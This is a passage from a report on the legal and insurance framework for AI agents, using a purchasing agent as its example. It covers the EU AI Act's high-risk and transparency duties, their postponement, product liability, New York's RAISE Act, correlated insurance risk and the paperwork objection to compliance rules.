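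The European Commission confirms that agents face these additional duties only if they count as high-risk. The listed uses include recruitment, managing workers, assessing creditworthiness and pricing life insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but not buying office supplies such as toner.

A company can nevertheless bring its agent under the rules by changing what it uses the agent for. If it used the purchasing agent to choose which job applicants to interview, the agent would probably become high-risk. The company would then also take on the provider's duties, because it had changed the agent's purpose.

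The main duties for high-risk systems resemble the design above. They appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the Act:

- The system must record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely.
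- The deployer must give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.
- If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, and then the authorities.

The Act even requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although a warning alone is unlikely to cure it.

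The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the date when providers would have to start reporting serious incidents to national authorities. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty has little to apply to before December 2027.

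Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 might remain exempt for years if regulators decided that replacing its model wasn't a significant design change, but most agents would lose the exemption quickly if they decided that it was.

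Some duties already apply to ordinary agents. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* reports that since August 2026, people who deal directly with an AI system must be told so unless it is obvious. If the purchasing agent emails a supplier's sales clerk to negotiate, the clerk should know she is writing to an AI system. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for smaller firms, the lower of the two applies. The Act sets the same maximum for deployers who neglect their duties for high-risk systems.

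The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly. The Office can inspect a company's premises, and it must publish its decisions with the companies' names. If a company withholds information, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The publication requirement and the fines fit the earlier evidence that publicity can change behaviour and that sanctions should target concealment.

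The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products first sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data if its product was defective, even if it wasn't careless. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives developers a reason to keep good logs. But the directive protects individuals and excludes property used only for business, so a supplier that lost money on forty wrong orders would have to rely on contract or negligence law.

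### Other rules and voluntary commitments

Outside the EU, new AI rules mostly apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of such models to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's incident-reporting rules, it targets catastrophic risks, so it doesn't cover smaller failures such as a bad toner order.

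Singapore's official guidance for companies that deploy agents recommends meaningful human responsibility as well as technical controls. It comes closest to the design above, but it is voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and its signatories are leading technology companies, not the businesses that use their agents.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Sanction | Ordinary agent deployers covered? |
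|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers | Use in a listed area such as hiring, or in certain regulated products | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Only for high-risk uses, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Mainly providers, and deployers for some content | A person deals with an AI system or sees certain AI-generated content | Same maximum fines | In part, since August 2026 |
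| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | A defective product harms a person, private property or personal data files | Compensation | Only if they substantially modify the product |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Developing such a model; a serious safety incident | Civil penalties | No |
| Singapore's guidance on agents | Nobody; it advises organisations that use agents | None | None | Yes, as advice |
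| White House accord | Its signatories, voluntarily | None in law | None in law | No |

A company that uses an AI purchasing agent therefore has few legal duties specific to AI. It answers to its suppliers under contract law, and it largely decides the rest of the accountability design itself.

This is more worrying when outsiders bear the losses than when the company does. Mohanty recommends combining voluntary commitments, which companies can agree on faster than governments can legislate, with independent verification. The earlier evidence from Gujarat suggests that how well this verification works would depend heavily on who chose and paid the verifier.

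### Insurance

A government or a large customer could also require deployers to carry insurance, which can make small companies more careful and ensure that victims get paid. The earlier company with $300,000 in assets turned down a $20,000 safeguard because it could lose only what it had. An insurer that covers the full $1 million loss would charge about $50,000 a year for the 5% risk without the safeguard and $10,000 for the 1% risk with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The company would then buy the safeguard because it would save $40,000 a year in premiums.

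The company wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily, though, because it expects to pay only $15,000 a year in damages if uninsured, while insurance and the safeguard would cost it $30,000. That is more than the $25,000 a year its agent earned in the earlier example, so a company required to insure would stop using the agent, as it should.

The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists and how much it helps. Insurers have little evidence for agents because public incident records don't include the number of runs. Charging every deployer the same $30,000 would remove the incentive. Insurers could begin by offering discounts for safeguards they can verify, such as a spending cap enforced outside the model, and adjust the discounts as claims come in.

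Exclusions are the other danger. Suppose the policy doesn't cover orders that nobody approved, and an employee switches off the approval gate. The agent then causes a supplier a $1 million loss. The insurer refuses to pay, the company pays its $300,000 and goes bankrupt, and the supplier loses $700,000 because of an exclusion it didn't know about. Many countries avoid this problem in compulsory car insurance by making the insurer pay the victim first and then recover what it can from the policyholder. The same rule for agents would raise premiums, but it would put the risk of a breached condition on the insurer, which wrote the condition and can check that it is met.

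Many insurers may be unwilling to offer such cover because agents can fail together. If 200 companies each have an independent 1% chance each year of losing $1 million, the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year and will rarely pay more than $6 million. If all 200 run the same agent and share a 1% chance of a bad update that hits them all, the insurer still expects to pay $2 million a year, but it has a 1% chance of owing $200 million. An insurer with $50 million would have to cap its payouts or exclude that kind of event.

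A faulty update to security software, not an AI agent, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, although Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute it to an ungoverned automated agent. They put the losses at between $5.4 billion and $10 billion. The outage still shows how much one supplier's mistake can cost its customers on the same day. Requiring the developer to release updates in stages, so that a bad one reaches ten companies before it reaches 200, would probably reduce such losses more than insurance would.

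### The paperwork objection

Critics can object that each duty in a design like this sounds reasonable alone, but that together they leave employees documenting the agent instead of supervising it. Europe's experience gives this objection some support. The preamble to the Omnibus concedes that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement allowed more time without fixing this.

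Review dates and outcome measures can help prevent rules from surviving merely because nobody wants the blame for removing them. Under this approach, a rule expires unless someone shows it is useful. The EU recently weakened one duty without this kind of evidence. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. The preamble cites the burden on smaller firms but gives no figures on whether trained staff made fewer mistakes. Lawmakers may have been right to relax the duty, but they would have had a better reason if someone had measured both the burden and the benefit.

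Sunset dates can weaken compliance, because a company that expects a rule to lapse may do the minimum until then. Justifying a controls budget every six months also creates paperwork. Outcome measures can reward a company for recording fewer failures, so someone outside the purchasing department has to check a sample.

Both tools work best on common failures. By the earlier calculation, a company with 10,000 orders a month could find out in about five months whether a control halves a failure rate of 20 per 10,000. It could never find out in time for a failure that occurs once in a million orders, so for such rare failures it has to rely on duties it can't fully test. Those duties should be few and specific, such as requiring a person to approve any contract longer than a year and having someone able to stop the agent at night. The critics' objection is strongest against detailed duties for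 small errors that the company can count, reverse and pay for on its own.
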